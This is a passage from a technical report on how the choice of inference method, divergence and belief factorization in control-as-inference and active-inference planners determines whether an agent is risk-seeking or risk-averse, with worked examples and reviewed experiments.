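Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also cover structured variational inference by adding a bonus of α times the entropy of the policy and letting λ and α vary separately. λ controls the agent's attitude to chance, and α controls how random its actions are. Structured inference keeps α positive and lets λ go to zero. Marginal inference sets α = 1/λ, so an agent that gambles less must also act more randomly. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) extends the list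 of entropy terms to active inference.

### Why MAP inference can be cautious

A MAP agent might seem certain to be reckless, since it bases its choice on one trajectory and can pick a lucky one. At λ = 0.1 it does the opposite and takes the certain payoff:

| Option | Outcome with the largest product | MAP score | Sum over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | wins 0, with probability 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
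| Left | wins 4, with probability 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Down | wins 1, with probability 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The MAP agent counts only one outcome for each action. Left has two outcomes with similar products, so it loses 40% of its total when the agent ignores one of them. Down has only one outcome and loses nothing. Right gets its score from the outcome in which the agent wins nothing, because that outcome is so probable.

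The MAP agent maximizes R − (1/λ) log(1/P), where R is the trajectory's reward and P is its probability. Every random event therefore lowers this objective, even if it doesn't affect the reward. Ten such coin flips lower it by 6.9 units of reward at λ = 1 and by 69 at λ = 0.1.

The penalty also makes the agent's choice depend on how much detail the designer puts into the model. Suppose a light comes on whenever the agent goes down, and it is equally likely to be red or green. If the model records the color, going down has two outcomes, each with a MAP score of 0.55 at λ = 0.1. The agent now goes right, even though the payoffs haven't changed. Marginal inference is unaffected because it adds the two outcomes together.

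At λ = 1, a chance of winning 10 outweighs the penalty. The MAP scores are about 2,203 for right, 27.3 for left and 2.7 for down, so the agent goes right. Between these extremes there is a narrow range in which it goes left:

| λ | MAP | Marginal inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Down | Left |
| 0.2 | Down | Right |
| 0.25 | Left | Right |
| 1 | Right | Right |

MAP is therefore neither risk-seeking nor risk-averse in general. Lowering λ makes exact conditioning nearly risk-neutral, but it reduces the weight a MAP agent gives to reward. With a small enough λ, the MAP agent picks the action with the most predictable result, even if that result is bad.

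### Plans that cannot react

A marginal MAP agent adds up all the outcomes of its actions, so a red or green light doesn't affect its choice. It can go wrong only when it has more than one decision to make. Suppose the agent can take a safe option with a reward of 0.7 or enter a game. In the game, the agent sees the result of a coin toss and then calls heads or tails. The reward is 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one.

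The best policy is to enter the game and call whatever the coin shows, which earns 1 every time. But a sequence of actions fixed in advance has to specify the call before the coin lands. "Enter, then call heads" has an expected reward of only 0.5, so a marginal MAP agent with a small λ takes the safe reward of 0.7 instead.

Letting the agent replan after each step doesn't help. If it entered the game, it would see the coin, make a new plan and call correctly. But it never enters, because it decides whether to enter by valuing the game as if it would have to call without seeing the coin.

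At λ = 1, the game's value is 1 under planning inference, 0.62 under marginal MAP and 0.31 under MAP, so only planning inference leads the agent to enter. Marginal MAP gives 0.62 because it treats the later call as fixed, while marginal inference with a uniform action prior gives the same value because it treats the call as random. Above about λ = 1.8, the marginal MAP agent enters because it is risk-seeking enough to gamble on a blind call. If it can replan, it then sees the coin and wins every time, so its risk-seeking makes up for its failure to plan on using what it sees.

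*Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) describes *conformant planning* as finding the best unconditional sequence of actions in a decision problem where the agent observes nothing. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) equates the value of conformant planning with marginal MAP. Marginal MAP is therefore the right calculation for a machine that must receive all its commands in advance, but it gives poor plans when the agent will be able to observe and respond.

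Marginal MAP is also harder to compute than planning inference. Planning inference alternates between averaging over the next state and maximizing over the next action, in the order they occur, so a backward recursion can handle one step at a time. Marginal MAP has to average over all the states before maximizing over any of the actions. This makes it NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently) even on tree-shaped models, where the other three types of inference are easy.

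An agent that maximizes can still react if it maximizes over policies. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, the most probable policy is by construction the one with the highest expected return, and in the coin problem this policy enters and calls correctly. Sampling a whole policy also differs from sampling each action separately. In an example from the same paper, an agent can stop and collect 1, or take a worthless action that may lead back to the same state. Sampling a policy gives the worthless action a probability of 27%, however likely it is to lead back. An agent that maximizes reward plus entropy can collect a new entropy bonus at each visit, so if the chance of coming back is 90%, it takes the worthless action 78% of the time.

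### Value belief propagation

A backward recursion has to store a value for every state, which is impossible in many realistic problems. For example, twenty machines that can each be working or broken have about a million joint states. The model can still be compact if each machine's condition depends on only a few others, which planners call a *factored* problem.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues developed *value belief propagation*, a version of belief propagation for factored problems that uses the entropy term of planning inference. Messages passed backward in time carry value estimates. Messages passed forward carry the probability of reaching each state, which helps the algorithm be most accurate about the states the agent is likely to visit. When the problem isn't factored, one pass in each direction gives the exact optimal policy, and the backward messages are the usual value recursion.

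In a factored problem, the algorithm makes two approximations. It requires local beliefs about small groups of variables to agree on any variable they share, but doesn't require them to be consistent with a single distribution over the whole state. It also replaces the entropy with its Bethe approximation. Like ordinary belief propagation, the algorithm may not converge, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues found that its plans tended to be better when it did. To help it converge, they start from ordinary belief propagation and gradually change the entropy term to the one for planning. They keep a small part of the old term, which has the same effect as a small entropy bonus for the policy.

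The Bethe approximation includes a penalty for dependence between variables that jointly affect a reward or a later state. Removing that penalty makes the problem concave, so a solver can't get stuck at a local optimum. The resulting value is also an upper bound on the true best value, so a search algorithm can safely discard an option if its upper bound is lower than the value another option guarantees.

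The upper bound can be loose, as an example with three fair coins shows. Suppose the agent receives 1 for each pair of coins that land on different sides. Each pair differs half the time, so the expected reward is 1.5. Local beliefs could have every pair always differ, which is impossible with three coins. These beliefs would still agree wherever they overlap, because each coin would land heads half the time. The upper bound therefore approaches 3 as λ approaches zero. The penalty for dependence rules out these beliefs and brings the Bethe value back to 1.5.

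The upper bound also compares well with an older planning method, *determinization in hindsight*. This method samples all the random events in advance, finds the best plan for each sample and averages the results, so the planner chooses knowing what is about to happen. If the agent in the coin game had to call before the coin landed, entering would be worth only 0.5, but a planner with hindsight would value it at 1 and give up the safe 0.7. Marginal MAP makes the opposite mistake by ignoring information that the agent will have. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues replaced the sampling in hindsight planning with a concave problem that gives an upper bound on the hindsight value, and proved that at λ = 1 their own bound is at least as tight as this one.

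### What the experiments found

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small factored problems with random dynamics. Each lasted four time steps, every variable had two possible values, and the agent received a reward of 1 if one particular variable had the right value at the end. The problems were small enough that the researchers could compute all the types of inference exactly and compare them with the approximate methods. They measured how random the dynamics were on a scale from 0 to 1.

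With highly random dynamics, value belief propagation estimated the best achievable value more accurately than any of the older types of inference and chose better next actions. Although it is approximate, it even beat exact marginal MAP, which solves a different problem from planning. The concave upper bounds also beat exact marginal MAP, but by less.

When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP instead beat value belief propagation. The types of inference hardly differ in that case, so the approximation error of value belief propagation matters more than the mismatch of the older methods. Marginal inference estimated values badly at low randomness but still chose good actions, as the theory predicts for tasks with a single goal.

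A separate test was designed to expose the inability to react. An agent takes six actions and must be at a goal location after the last one. It also controls a knob with settings from 0 to 5. With the knob at 5, the agent can jump straight to the goal from any other location, but the action it needs depends on its location, which it can't know in advance. With the knob at 0, any jump leads to the goal. Finishing at the goal earns a reward of 1 with the knob at 5 and 0.33 at any lower setting.

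Value belief propagation left the knob at 5, waited, and jumped to the goal with its last action, earning a reward of 1. The comparison method, a version of the established planner SOGBOFA that approximates marginal MAP, spent its first five actions turning the knob down to 0 and earned 0.33, even though it replanned at every step. A perfect MAP agent would average about 0.13. The result shows that an agent can lower its own reward by using its actions to make its surroundings more predictable, even when the only fault is in how it plans. It doesn't show how often such failures occur, because the researchers built the problem to make marginal MAP fail and note that they could make the gap as large as they liked.

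The last set of experiments used six domains from a 2011 international planning competition, including elevator control, traffic and computer network management. Each domain has ten problems of increasing difficulty, with 40 steps per run. Four domains are almost deterministic, with randomness below 0.05. Value belief propagation was competitive with the best older methods on these four but had no general advantage. It clearly beat SOGBOFA on the other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin, which have average randomness of 0.18 and 0.23. No domain reached the range of randomness in which value belief propagation had dominated on the small problems.

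In these results, the main advantage of value belief propagation is its consistency, since it roughly matched the best method in each domain. The results are weaker evidence of how it would perform under time pressure, because it could use up to 150,000 rounds of message passing for each decision, and SOGBOFA had as much time as it needed for 500 updates. The researchers also ran every method with look-aheads of 4 and 9 steps and kept the better result for each problem, because looking further ahead sometimes made the estimates worse.

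The elevator domain was the only one in which a simpler planner, ARollout, did noticeably worse than the rest. ARollout approximates marginal inference and evaluates each next action as though all later actions will be random. Wu and Khardon (2022), in *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces*, explain that in a domain that combines rewards with a large penalty, this assumption can make every action look dangerous, so a planner that optimizes only the current action chooses to do nothing. They also compared implementations and concluded that SOGBOFA's advantage over simpler planners comes from its inference strategy, which optimizes the later actions as well.

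Correcting the type of inference doesn't always make much difference. Nuijten and colleagues compared ordinary belief propagation with value belief propagation in three grid worlds, over 1,000 episodes each. On a frozen lake with hidden holes, the success rate was 52% with ordinary belief propagation and 55% with value belief propagation, which is within the margin of error. In a cave with hidden pits and a monster, the success rate rose from 1% to 5.5%. In the third world, where the agent can inspect rocks before collecting them, both agents ignored the rocks and walked straight to the exit. Success in these worlds depends largely on gathering information about an unknown layout, and neither agent's objective assigns value to that information in itself.

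## How the choice of divergence sets the attitude to risk

The choice of divergence can change an agent's attitude to risk. One argument that sounds convincing is that minimizing KL(q ‖ p) should make the agent risk-seeking. Minimizing this divergence lets an approximation ignore all but one peak of the target distribution, and the exact posterior given success has its highest peaks at lucky trajectories. According to this argument, a "mode-seeking" approximation should therefore concentrate on a lucky trajectory.

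Whether this is true depends on whether the agent can change its beliefs about the dynamics and on which distribution comes first in the divergence. In the most common setup, where the dynamics are fixed and the agent's own distribution comes first, the argument's conclusion is backwards.

### Mode-seeking and mass-covering fits

A *mode-seeking* or *zero-forcing* approximation avoids putting probability where the target has very little, even if it misses part of the target as a result. A *mass-covering* approximation tends to cover all the regions where the target has high probability, even if it also covers improbable ones. In the earlier example of an obstacle that can be passed on either side, a mode-seeking fit with only one peak concentrates on one side, while a mass-covering fit spreads over both.

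The Rényi divergence has a number α, its *order*, that moves between these two behaviors:

D_α(q ‖ p) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ q(τ)^α p(τ)^(1−α)

The order α can be any positive number except 1, and as α approaches 1 the formula becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p). (Some papers use α for a temperature or an entropy bonus, which is unrelated.) The sum equals the average of (q/p)^(α−1) under q. When α is large, this average depends mostly on the trajectories that are much more probable under q than under p, so the best fit avoids making any trajectory much more probable than p does.

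*Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki, 2026) illustrates this with two bell curves, p and q, of equal width and with centers two standard deviations apart. At α = 0.5, the region where the curves overlap contributes most to the divergence. As α grows, the largest contribution moves into the tail of q farthest from p. The divergence rises from 0.2 at α = 0.1 to 2 at α = 1 and 6 at α = 3.

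### Changing the order with the dynamics fixed

In the three-option example with λ = 1, let x be the end state. An agent that keeps the model's odds has the distribution q(a, x) = π(a) p(x | a), so it can only change π. The exact posterior is p(x | a) exp(r(x)) / Z, where Z is about 2,234 and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting both into the Rényi divergence turns the sum into

Z^(α−1) × Σₐ π(a)^α E[exp((1−α) r) | a]

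The true odds p(x | a) appear once with the power α and once with the power 1 − α, so they combine into an ordinary average. To minimize the divergence while keeping the probabilities of the three options at a total of one, π(a)^(α−1) × E[exp((1−α) r) | a] has to be the same for every option. Solving for π gives

π(a) ∝ (E[exp((1−α) r) | a])^(1/(1−α))

For other reward scales, λr replaces r. The policies at λ = 1 are:

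| Order α | Right | Left | Down | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 98.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 6.6% | 1.0% | 1.07 |
| near 1 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 19.2% | 33.9% | 46.9% | 1.34 |
| very large | 21.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% | 1.21 |

Every row uses the same model, rewards and exact posterior. Only the divergence changes, and this alone makes each of the three options the favorite in turn. The row near 1 corresponds to structured variational inference, while in the row near 0 the agent gambles as it does under the exact posterior. The agent becomes more risk-averse as the fit becomes more zero-forcing.

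This happens because the agent can't keep an option's good outcomes and drop its bad ones. If it always takes one option, the ratio q/p for each outcome is 2,234 divided by exp(r), because the true odds cancel. The ratio is 2,234 for a payoff of 0, 822 for 1, 41 for 4, and only 0.1 for 10. A zero-forcing fit therefore has to avoid the low payoffs. Going right leads to a payoff of 0 nine times out of ten, going left does so half the time, and going down never does. With a very large α, only the worst outcome of each option counts, so right and left become equally unattractive.

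An order of 0.5 need not come close to balancing risks, even though it balances two kinds of statistical error and is the only order at which the Rényi divergence doesn't depend on which distribution comes first. In the example, an agent that uses this order goes right 92% of the time. Kataoka and colleagues suggest it as a baseline for risk-seeking control, noting that it worked well in earlier experiments with Bayesian neural networks.

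The order α also can't be chosen separately from the reward scale λ, because the agent's attitude to risk depends on the product (1−α)λ. Left is the most probable option when α is between about 1 − 0.19/λ and 1 + 0.61/λ. At λ = 1 this range runs from 0.81 to 1.61. At λ = 10 it shrinks to between 0.98 and 1.06, so small changes in α can change which option the agent takes. It goes right almost every time at α = 0.95, left almost every time at α = 1, and down 96% of the time at α = 1.1. Raising λ to make the agent less random is therefore safe only if α is very close to 1.

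### Swapping the two distributions

"Minimize the divergence between the approximation and the posterior" is an incomplete instruction, because it doesn't say which distribution goes first. If the exact posterior goes first and the dynamics are still fixed, the best policy becomes

π(a) ∝ (E[exp(α r) | a])^(1/α)

With its own distribution second in the divergence, the agent is risk-seeking at every positive order, and more so as α rises. At order 1, which is KL(p ‖ q), the policy gives each action exactly its posterior probability, so the agent goes right 98.6% of the time. At order 2 it goes right 99.4% of the time, whereas down was the most likely action at the same order when the agent's distribution came first.

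The two versions are connected. For orders between 0 and 1,

D_α(q ‖ p) = α/(1 − α) × D_(1−α)(p ‖ q)

Swapping the distributions thus has the same effect on the best fit as replacing α with 1 − α. The table lists "near 0" instead of 0 because at α = 0 the divergence is zero for any policy that gives every option some probability, so it can't single one out. When α is just above 0, 1 − α is just below 1, so the best policy is close to the one that minimizes KL(p ‖ q), the standard mass-covering fit.

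With the dynamics fixed, mass-covering leads the agent to gamble. The trajectory "go right and win" holds 98.6% of the posterior's probability, so the agent has to give it substantial probability to cover the posterior. It can do this only by going right, even though it will usually lose.

### From one choice to many

The calculation carries over to problems with many steps. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, prove that the best policy is proportional to exp Q, with

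Q(s, a) = λ r(s, a) + 1/(1−α) × log E[exp((1−α) V(s′))]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

As α approaches 0, the first line becomes the optimistic recursion of exact conditioning. As α approaches 1, the exponential average becomes the ordinary expected value of structured inference. When α is above 1, the same formula gives bad outcomes extra weight.

Their result agrees with the three-option calculation, though the notation makes this hard to see at first. They minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, and write the order as 1 + η. The agent then minimizes a quantity approximately equal to the expected cost plus η/2 times the variance of the cost, where the cost includes a term for the randomness of the policy. The agent avoids variance when η is positive (an order above 1) and seeks it when η is negative. These signs match those in the table because the agent's distribution comes first in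 their divergence.

If the dynamics are deterministic, Ito and Kashima show that every order gives the same policy. In the version of the example with certain payoffs, the agent goes left 58% of the time whatever the value of α. Fixing the dynamics introduces no error in that case, because the agent can match the exact posterior's policy. The agent's own random choices still make its trajectories unpredictable, but only chance in the environment affects its attitude to risk.

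For linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the average action of their policy matches that of classical risk-sensitive control. To see the effect of the order α, suppose the cost from the next step onward is half the squared distance from a target, λ is 1, and a random disturbance with variance 1 acts on the system. When choosing its action, the agent in effect multiplies the weight on the squared distance by 1/(2−α). This factor is one half near α = 0, 1 at α = 1, and 2 at α = 1.5. At α = 2 it becomes infinite, because rare large disturbances make the exponentiated cost infinite whatever the agent does. Only a risk-averse agent can reach such a limit.

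Kataoka and colleagues extend the equivalence to systems that move in continuous time and find the same signs: control is risk-averse when the order is above 1 and risk-seeking when it is below 1. Their λ divides the cost, so it corresponds to 1/λ here. In this report's notation, their risk parameter is λ(α − 1), the same product as before with the sign changed for costs.

In continuous time, however, the order α also changes the penalty for pushing the system away from its uncontrolled motion. In the equivalent risk-sensitive problem, this penalty is proportional to 1/α for a fixed reward scale. A more risk-averse controller is therefore penalized less for pushing hard against disturbances, while a risk-seeking controller tends to tolerate them. An engineer who wants to change only the attitude to risk has to adjust the penalty to compensate. The equivalence also requires the noise and the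 controls to act on the system through the same channels. Kataoka and colleagues leave methods for solving the minimization to future work.

Ito and Kashima tested a version of soft actor-critic with an adjustable order. They trained it to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum of length 1, then lengthened the pendulum to 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. Policies trained with different orders performed about equally well on the original pendulum, but the more risk-averse ones lost less performance on the longer pendulums. At an order of 1.02, the distribution of costs hardly changed, while ordinary soft actor-critic often incurred very high costs at length 1.5.

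The experiment is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Ito and Kashima selected a single trained policy for each order. The standard pendulum simulation also has no random disturbances after its random start, so by their theorem the optimal policy would be the same at every order. The differences probably come from the learning process or from limits on the policies the network can represent. Learning also failed whenever the order was more than 0.03 away from 1, because the algorithm exponentiates estimates of total cost and the numbers become unmanageable. Ito and Kashima note that this problem affects risk-sensitive learning with exponential utility in general, and that the usable range depends on the size of the costs.

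### Letting beliefs about the dynamics vary

The order α no longer affects the agent's actions if the agent may also choose what to believe about outcomes. An unrestricted fit can then match the exact posterior, where every Rényi divergence is zero. In the example at λ = 1, the agent goes right 98.6% of the time for every α.

Suppose instead that the agent must always pick the same option but can hold any belief about the result. The smallest possible divergence for an option is then minus the logarithm of its exact posterior probability. This is 0.014 for right, 4.39 for left and 6.71 for down. These values are also the same at every order, so the agent always goes right.

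A mode-seeking fit can therefore settle on "go right and win" and ignore everything else, as the argument about mode-seeking claims, but only when the agent's beliefs about the dynamics are free. A mass-covering fit with the same freedom gambles just as much. The recklessness comes from the posterior and from the agent's freedom to believe it will be lucky. Even MAP planning, which keeps only the single most probable trajectory, chose the safe option at λ = 0.1.

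Some algorithms give the agent this freedom on purpose. *Variational model-based policy optimization* (Chow and colleagues, 2021) learns a dynamics model that is biased toward good outcomes and uses it to improve the policy. The *risk-sensitive variational actor-critic* (rsVAC), by Granados and colleagues, extends a similar approach to random rewards and risk-averse policies.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the first, it keeps the policy fixed and tilts the model's probabilities for rewards and next states, with β = 1/λ. A positive β gives the same kind of optimistic beliefs as exact conditioning. In the second, it trains the policy on transitions generated by the tilted model and subtracts a penalty for the distance between the tilted model and the real one.

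A negative β makes the same procedure pessimistic. In the three-option example with β = −1, the tilted model puts the chance of winning at about 1 in 200,000 for going right and 1.8% for going left. With the penalty included, going right is worth 0.11, left 0.67 and down 1.00, so the agent goes down, whereas with β = 1 it goes right.

Both versions fit their beliefs by minimizing KL(q ‖ p), the standard mode-seeking divergence, but their target distributions differ. In the risk-averse version, a negative β makes low rewards probable under the target. This shifts the model towards bad outcomes, while the policy is still optimized to do well despite them. Granados and colleagues acknowledge that this version is no longer guaranteed to improve the objective in each round.

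The first test of rsVAC used a small grid where inference can be exact. The agent has to walk from one corner to a goal past a cliff, and its moves sometimes go in a random direction. Falling brings a large penalty and sends the agent back to the start. Over 1,000 episodes, the policy trained with β = 1 took the shortest path and occasionally fell. The policy trained with β = −0.5 stayed away from the cliff altogether and took longer. Ordinary Q-learning, which is risk-neutral, took a route between the two and rarely fell.

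In the second test, an agent starts at the center of a square, and its movements are noisy. If it leaves through the bottom edge, its reward grows with its distance from the vertical center line, up to 100 at the corners. If it leaves through the left or right side, it loses 100. With β = 2, most episodes ended close to a corner, where a small disturbance can push the agent out through the side. With β = −2, most ended near the middle of the bottom edge. With β = 100, which is close to risk-neutral, most ended in between. As expected, the learned pessimistic model moved the agent toward the dangerous sides, and the optimistic one moved it toward high rewards as if the sides posed no risk.

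The third set of tests used simulated robots, including a pole balanced on a cart, a running "cheetah" and a swimmer. Granados and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the reward in part of each environment. The noise averages zero, so it shouldn't matter to a risk-neutral agent. The time a robot spends in the noisy region therefore indicates its attitude to risk. Over ten training runs, the risk-averse version of rsVAC learned to avoid the noise and earned higher returns than three other risk-averse methods. One of those, mean-variance policy iteration, also avoided the noise in all three environments, but gave up more reward to do so. In a separate comparison, changing β made the robots either seek or avoid the noisy region.

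These results show that tilted beliefs can control an agent's attitude to risk in fairly complex tasks. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula, because the algorithm in the continuous tests didn't follow it exactly. Granados and colleagues removed the penalty for biased beliefs from the value estimates, since it made learning unstable and had no noticeable effect on the attitude to risk. They also found it helped to add a second value estimate, trained only on real experience, to keep the model's optimistic or pessimistic bias from reinforcing itself.

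In the three-option example, removing the penalty makes the same β produce a considerably stronger attitude to risk. Without the penalty, the agent values each option at the full payoff it expects under its distorted beliefs. It then goes right for positive values of β below about 9.5, compared with about 5.3 when the penalty is included. On the pessimistic side, it goes down for values between zero and −3.6, instead of between zero and −1.6.

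Because β is difficult to choose, Granados and colleagues also offer a way to set it automatically. The designer limits how far the believed dynamics may move from the real ones at each step, and the algorithm adjusts β until the limit holds. In the grid, β converged to the same value from different starting points, and the optimistic version earned about as much as Q-learning. The agent's attitude to risk then depends on this limit and on the environment, rather than being set directly by the designer.

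### Risk-seeking that grows during optimization

An agent's attitude to risk can even change while it is working out a single plan. In *input inference for control*, a method for planning the movements of robots and similar systems, the agent treats a desired trajectory as if it had observed it, then infers which actions would explain the observation. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) uses Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions throughout, which keeps the calculations manageable when the system is nonlinear.

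Many methods leave the reward scale fixed, but this one estimates λ along with the plan. (Watson and colleagues call it α.) It first infers states and actions using the current λ, then updates λ, and uses the inferred actions as the starting point for the next round. Apart from a constraint on how much λ can change at once, the update is

λ = number of target values / expected total squared error

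The error is the weighted distance from the desired trajectory. When the expected error halves, λ doubles. A plan that gets closer to its target therefore has a larger λ, which makes the agent more risk-seeking. Watson and colleagues describe this effect.

The expected error in the update comes from the agent's own beliefs, which are already optimistic. Suppose random noise with variance 1 affects the result of an action, and the agent predicts that the action will miss its target by some distance. When the agent conditions on hitting the target, with the action held fixed, it divides the predicted miss by 1 + λ. A predicted miss of 2 becomes 1 at λ = 1 and 0.2 at λ = 9, although neither the action nor the noise has changed.

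If the predicted miss is 2, λ settles at 1/3 after repeated updates. If a better action reduces the predicted miss to 1.2, λ settles at about 2.3. If the predicted miss falls to 1 or less, so that the noise alone could account for it, λ grows without limit. With a predicted miss of 0.5, for example, λ rises from 1 to 1.8, 2.5 and then 3.3. The optimistic forecast makes the target look closer, which raises λ and makes the next forecast more optimistic. Watson and colleagues limit the size of each update and warn that, without such control, the agent can exploit uncertainty in its own predictions as well as chance in the environment.

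They nevertheless regard the rising λ as useful. A small λ gives the agent little reason to reduce the cost, but starting with a large one makes it overly aggressive, and it may settle on trajectories that the real system can't follow. Starting low and increasing λ lets the agent explore before it commits. The agent's optimism also draws it toward uncertain actions that might bring it close to the target. This can be worthwhile if the uncertainty comes from a poorly known model and the agent can learn from trying those actions.

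When the uncertainty is ordinary noise, exact conditioning mainly makes the agent correct its errors less strongly. In the quadratic case described earlier, it multiplies the weight of a deviation by 1/(1 + λ), so an agent at λ = 9 gives deviations a tenth of their true weight. Kataoka and colleagues likewise found that risk-seeking controllers tolerate disturbances instead of using effort to resist them.

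Watson and Peters (2021), in *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference*, note that λ must be positive in this method, so the agent can approach risk-neutrality but never become risk-averse. They call risk-seeking an inherent issue for control as inference. That claim is too broad, because an order above 1 or a negative β produces caution within the same framework, but it does apply to methods that condition on success and let the result affect the agent's beliefs about the dynamics. They also caution that λ doesn't correspond exactly to the risk parameter of classical control, because other terms in the objective affect the plan.

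One of their experiments gives a hint of how much the treatment of chance matters in practice. They planned swing-up movements for a pendulum and for a pole on a cart, both with random disturbances. One version of the method planned for the disturbances, and the other ignored them. Over 100 simulated runs of the pendulum, the middle 80% of costs ranged from about 13,500 to 21,500 for the version that planned for the disturbances, and from 12,800 to 17,100 for the version that ignored them. Ignoring the disturbances also led to lower costs on the cart.

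An agent that leaves chance out of its planning can't count on good luck, so excessive optimism could explain the difference. Watson and Peters instead suggest that their approximations become less accurate as uncertainty grows, and that the extra uncertainty weakens the controller's corrections. They didn't separate these explanations, and the weaker corrections may themselves result from the optimism.

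## What factorized beliefs do to active-inference agents

The designer chooses a family of beliefs, and the divergence determines which member of that family the agent settles on. Active-inference agents usually have *factorized* beliefs, which store one large distribution over actions, states and observations as a product of smaller ones. This saves a lot of memory. Nuijten and colleagues calculate that a complete table of beliefs for a small T-maze, with five locations and four steps, needs 180,256 numbers, and that the count grows exponentially with the number of steps. But a product can leave out connections between variables, and planning depends on the connection between an action and its result.

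### Mean-field and Bethe beliefs

A full mean-field family leaves out every connection. For an action a and an end state x, the agent's belief is q(a) × q(x), so learning the action would tell it nothing about the end state. Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2021), in *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing*, give the usual way to fit such beliefs. The algorithm updates one factor at a time and holds the others still:

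log q(a) = Σₓ q(x) log p(a, x) + constant

Here p(a, x) is the target. In control as inference, it is the model's probability multiplied by exp(λr). The algorithm then updates q(x) in the same way and repeats both updates until neither factor changes.

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) traces how active inference moved away from full mean-field beliefs. Friston and colleagues used these in their 2013 and 2015 models. From 2016, their models used a partial version in which beliefs about each state depend on the plan, but states at different times are independent once the plan is known. Later models used the Bethe approximation.

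Bethe beliefs keep a joint distribution for each small group of neighboring variables, such as a state, the action taken there and the next state. Groups that share a variable have to agree about it. The Bethe free energy is

F = Σ KL(q_group ‖ factor) + Σᵢ (dᵢ − 1) H(qᵢ)

The first sum compares each group with the corresponding part of the model. The second sum corrects for counting shared variables more than once, where dᵢ is the number of groups that contain variable i and H is entropy.

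### How the starting point can decide the action

Suppose an agent with full mean-field beliefs faces the three-option problem and initially intends to go left. It first updates its belief about the end state. Going left can only lead to a payoff of 4 or 0, so q(x) puts all its probability on those two end states. It then updates its belief about the action. Right and down can't lead to either of those end states, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so both options get probability zero. The agent still intends to go left, and further updates change nothing.

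The same thing happens if it starts with right or down. Each option is a fixed point of the updates, so the starting point determines the action. These solutions differ greatly in how closely they fit the exact posterior, but the algorithm never compares them.

An agent that starts undecided can't even complete the first update, because no end state is possible under all three options. To avoid the zeros, suppose the agent slips 1% of the time and carries out one of the other two options instead. At λ = 0.1, the exact posterior is still almost even between the three options, but the mean-field updates lead to very different answers:

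| Starting probabilities: right / left / down | Final belief |
|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | Left, about 99% |
| 40% / 35% / 25% | Right, about 99% |
| 25% / 35% / 40% | Down, about 99% |

The agent becomes nearly certain about a choice whose options have almost equal probability under the exact posterior. A slight initial preference reinforces itself because favoring an option makes the agent consider that option's end states more likely, which makes it favor the option more.

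Lock-in also depends on the reward scale. With the same 1% chance of slipping and λ = 1, the prize of 10 draws the agent away from the other two options, and the agent ends up going right from every starting point.

### Treating successive states as independent

Partial mean-field beliefs remove this problem in the three-option example because they allow the end state to depend on the option. Problems can return when a plan takes more than one step. Suppose that after going left or right, the agent sees a light that shows whether it has won, with green meaning a win, and collects the payoff one step later. The light and the payoff always match. If the agent treats them as independent and gives both colors and both payoffs some probability, it also gives some to "green light, no payoff", which has zero probability under its model. This makes the divergence infinite, so the agent can only be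 certain of winning or certain of losing.

The effect on expected free energy is large. With λ = 1 and the risk term calculated on the final payoff, the scores are as follows, where lower is better:

| Beliefs about right and left | Right | Left | Down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct odds | 8.68 | 7.31 | 9.00 | Left |
| Certain of winning | 0.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 | Right |
| Certain of losing | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.00 | Down |

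Adding the complexity penalty for departing from the model doesn't change any of these choices. An observer could therefore think the agent is risk-seeking or very cautious, when it actually chooses this way because it fails to represent a coin toss.

Gottwald and Braun simulated several kinds of agent in a grid world and concluded that mean-field agents may fail to show goal-directed behavior even in this simple task. They consider the mean-field approximation too strong for any environment in which the current state depends on earlier ones in a partly random way. They add that it can be good enough for perception when a single hidden cause explains what the agent sees, and that its simple updates are easier to relate to signals between neurons.

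They found a second cause of odd behavior. In the most common form of active inference, the expected free energy is part of the target but is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so the target changes as the agent updates those beliefs. Most implementations ignore this and minimize one free energy for states and another for actions. In the grid world, agents that took the dependence into account could behave very differently from agents that ignored it. Knowing an agent's preferences and model isn't enough to tell which of the two it does.

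Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković (2018), in *Active inference, belief propagation, and the Bethe approximation*, replaced mean-field beliefs with Bethe beliefs, which can represent the link between the light and the payoff. According to Gottwald and Braun, Schwöbel et al. also multiplied the preferences directly into the model instead of using expected free energy, which made their agent a form of control as inference. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, instead describes their method as passing messages about future states while keeping a fixed expected free energy score for each plan. If Gottwald and Braun are right, this agent differs from the earlier mean-field ones in both its beliefs and its objective, so comparing them can't show how much the better beliefs contributed.

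In the three-option example, Bethe beliefs are exact, so at λ = 1 an agent that multiplies its preferences into the model gambles, just as it would under exact conditioning. A mean-field agent that happened to converge on left would earn about twice as much.

### The outcome-blind agent

Factorization can also change the agent's objective. Champion and colleagues treated active inference as ordinary variational message passing, with a full mean-field family over the hidden variables. They found that this simplifies the expected free energy so much that preferences no longer affect the choice of plan. The resulting agent, which they call an "outcome-blind certainty seeker", instead favors unambiguous states, in which it can predict its observations well.

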